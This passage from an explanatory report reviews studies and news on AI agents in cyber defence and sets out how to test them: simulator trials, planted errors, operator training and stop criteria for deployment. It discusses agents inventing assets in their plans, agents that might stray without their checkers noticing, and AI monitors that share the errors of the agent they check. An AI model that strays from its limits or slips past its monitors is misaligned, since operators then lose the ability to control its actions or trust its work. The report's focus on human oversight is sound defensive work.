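A 2025 trial cited by Aref and colleagues paired people with cognitive agents in a cyber defence game. In *Who/What is My Teammate?* (2021), a more general experiment on human-AI teams, all-AI teams performed best, followed by mixed teams and then all-human teams. Members of mixed teams also rated their team's shared understanding 58% lower than members of all-human teams did. This lower rating matters for a SOC because operators who don't share the agent's picture of an incident will struggle to take over when the agent fails.

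Aref and colleagues tested an interface in a study published in October 2026. They recruited 83 software and IT workers through an online marketplace to defend six connected cloud systems, and analysed the results of the 80 who finished. In each of 40 rounds, the player chose one system to protect while an AI attacker chose one to attack. Half the players also saw a forecast, shown as probabilities on the lines between the systems, but no recommendation.

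Players with the forecast protected 85.9% of the data by value and those without it 85.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Players with the forecast finished sooner, in 378 seconds on average against 460. They may have used it to concentrate on the likeliest targets, or they may have followed it without thinking. Aref and colleagues point out that showing some players wrong forecasts would help to separate these explanations.

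The experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The attacker could take at most one system per round, so if all six had been equally valuable, a player who lost one every round would still have scored 83%. With 40 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect only a fairly large effect. Players also chose which version to join.

The results also changed during the session, which the average does not show. Two automated defenders did better than the people in rounds 11 to 20, but slightly worse in the last ten, when the attacker had mostly stopped choosing at random. People also tended to avoid a system they had just failed to protect, choosing it again only 8–13% of the time, compared with 17% if they had picked at random. An attacker could exploit this habit by striking the same system twice.

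### An AI planner and 17 blue teams

In *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, Sarjakivi and Moilanen tested an agent on a slower task. In NATO's 2025 Locked Shields exercise, 17 defending ("blue") teams received the same orders and planned how to protect a fictional country's military systems and infrastructure. The researchers gave the material to five versions of a planning agent, each running on three language models. They compared the agents' plans with the teams' reports, and three experts who had led national teams rated them.

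The best version scored 7 out of 10. With GPT-5, it also set priorities that all the experts accepted, while every other combination of version and model invented some of the assets to defend or left some out. The agents proposed teams that were on average 85% smaller than the real ones. Some of that gap may be because the real teams had more people than they needed, since the most successful ones were also smaller than average, but only by 23%.

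An experienced commander would immediately notice a team one-seventh of the usual size, but might well overlook one invented asset in a long list. Nobody knows which errors commanders would catch, because none of them planned with the agent. Quality varied a lot between runs, and the researchers ran each combination three times and kept the best answer, so a commander who runs the agent once should expect a worse one.

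The table separates the tests of a team or an interface from those of an agent alone.

| Experiment | What it compared | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| **Blakely and colleagues** | Teams with and without an agent | Operators and agent together |
| **Du and colleagues** | People and a cognitive model, playing separately | People alone and a program alone |
| ***Who/What is My Teammate?*** | Human, mixed and AI-only teams | The make-up of the team |
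| **Aref and colleagues** | People with and without a forecast | An interface |
| **Sarjakivi and Moilanen** | An agent's plans and those of human teams | The agent alone |
| **Tang and colleagues, chat logs** | More and less experienced users of an assistant | How people use an agent |
| **Tang and colleagues, agent runs** | Autonomous agents and human teams | The agent alone |

Bono's phishing trial planted errors in an agent's advice, which neither the games nor the competition did. It remains the better model for a SOC that wants to know which errors its analysts will catch.

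### From the simulator to supervised use

A simulator is the right place to test whether the agent does harm. The defence company QinetiQ developed a test process for the UK's defence laboratory and applied it to agents that three other firms had trained. The process measured how well users of a military network could carry out their missions in four conditions: no attack and no agent, an attack but no agent, an attack with the agent defending, and the agent running without an attack. An agent will spend most of its time in use in the last condition, which is easy to overlook.

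QinetiQ then moved the best agent to a more realistic environment and found that the two environments were configured differently. Testers should expect more surprises on a working network, where other security products also act automatically. They need separate logs for each product, or they may credit the agent with another product's block.

Operators should join the testing while the agent is still in the simulator. They can work through recorded incidents with planted errors, and designers can change a confusing screen before anyone has built a procedure around it. QinetiQ lists the interaction between agents and operators as future work.

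An exercise adds live attackers, fatigue and disagreements within the team. It should include a shift handover, a lost connection and an order to stop. Tucker (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help in a November exercise.

Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes an exercise in which executives from 14 technology firms discussed an imaginary cyber war in 2027. Afterwards, the US Army wanted a "risk continuum" that might give agents more autonomy in a conflict than in peacetime. Discussion exercises can raise the question of whether to allow this, but they can't measure whether the extra autonomy would work. If an army plans to loosen the limits on agents in wartime, operators need to practise under those looser limits beforehand.

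The last step is supervised use on the real network. At first, the agent should only record what it would have done, so that analysts can compare its choices with their own. It can then act with approval. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) describes a similar approach in the US Army. A task force set up in April trained agents in a sealed environment, then let them work in the Army's network. People check the work and retrain the agents before the next task, and the command gradually loosens the limits. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, says none of the agents has strayed so far. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the people checking the agents would notice if one strayed.

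### Teaching operators the agent's limits

Bowers and colleagues compared ways to prepare people for an AI partner. Each of their 60 participants flew a simulated aircraft in search of hostile targets, alongside a second aircraft controlled by an agent. Beforehand, a third read a six-page description of the agent, a third had a practice round with it, and the rest had neither.

Average scores were nearly identical, but the groups behaved differently. Readers were the quickest to give the dangerous work to the agent, whose tougher aircraft could better survive it, but they became too cautious to reach the highest scores. People who had practised were more willing to let the agent run automatically, though they reported more effort and frustration. Seven participants gave the agent so many detailed orders that they neglected their own aircraft.

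Participants most valued knowing how the agent made decisions and where it was stronger or weaker than they were. Most found the agent's exact formulas useless during play. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining written material, structured practice and time to experiment.

For a cyber defence agent, the written part could be one page on what the agent can't see, which mistakes it tends to make and how to stop the agent. In the university SOC described earlier, that page would have included a warning that the Companion had no information that Cloudflare tunnels were common on campus. In practice sessions, the agent should fail in several of these ways, and operators should have to notice, intervene and recover. The acceptance test should then use different errors, or it will measure only whether operators remember the training. After a major update to the agent, operators need a new page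 and new practice sessions.

### Results that should stop a deployment

The organisation should write down what would stop the deployment before it sees any results. Afterwards, people who have spent a year on the project will find reasons to excuse a failure. The accountable person should make the decision, with results from testers who did not build the agent. Any of these results should stop the agent from going into service as planned:

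- Operators make more harmful mistakes with the agent than without it.
- An operator approves a planted error that would have done permanent damage.
- The stop control or a promised rollback fails.
- When there is no attack, the agent disrupts a service more than the service's owner has agreed to accept.
- Operators can't say, when the exercise pauses, what the agent has changed or whether it is waiting for them.

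The second rule is strict because operators who catch all 30 planted errors of a serious kind might still miss up to about 10% of such errors in service. A single miss among the 30 is therefore a good reason to change the interface or the procedure and repeat the test with new errors.

A team that stops a deployment can still use the agent in a more limited role. The operators who missed 12 of 20 errors could still use it to gather evidence, but decide on containment without seeing its recommendation. If the problem is a faulty rollback, the agent can keep making proposals while engineers repair the rollback. But a lower average error rate or a faster response should not excuse any of these failures.

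### Do people still add anything?

Some will object that this testing preserves a role people should no longer have. Once an agent makes few mistakes, operators who refuse good advice lower the team's accuracy, as in the example with 1,000 recommendations, and also slow the team down. The agents are improving quickly, too. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the hardest practice network the UK's AI Security Institute had built.

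That was a test of attack, and defence has looked harder for agents. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes a US student competition in April in which Anthropic entered a team of up to 32 agents that worked mostly on their own. The agents finished seventh out of 11, against teams of eight students. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the only team to solve all 36 challenges in a November 2025 hacking contest was human, and that the best AI team solved 32. But the AI-assisted teams were several times faster, and newer models have since appeared, so neither result reliably justifies keeping people involved.

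Accountability is a better reason, but it requires only that someone set the agent's limits and answer for the results, not that they approve each action.

Local knowledge gives people a role during an incident. In the NCSC post, Chismon quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. A competition gives every team the same written facts, but in a company someone may have to learn by phone that payroll is running late, or persuade a factory manager to accept an hour's outage. This advantage will shrink as people record such facts for agents to use, but some facts will first come up during the incident.

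The strongest reply is that agents can share errors. Suppose an agent makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. A second agent that independently caught 90% of them would leave two. But if the second agent ran on the same model and was unable to detect 15 of the 20 for that reason, it would leave at least 15. Operators who caught only 40% would leave 12, so they would be the better check despite being much worse judges overall.

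This works only if people make different mistakes from the agent. Tang and colleagues found some evidence that they do. The agents did better than the human teams in most categories, but people solved more of the challenges that involved working out what a compiled program does. The same study shows that the benefit is easily lost, because a participant who runs nearly every suggested command adds no independent check.

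A SOC can decide separately for each kind of action whether the agent needs approval. If tests show that operators catch few of the agent's errors, reject a lot of its good advice and could easily reverse the mistakes they miss, the agent should act without approval and people should review a sample of its actions afterwards. Where a missed error would be permanent, even a modest catch rate can justify waiting for approval, provided operators form their own view before they see the agent's.
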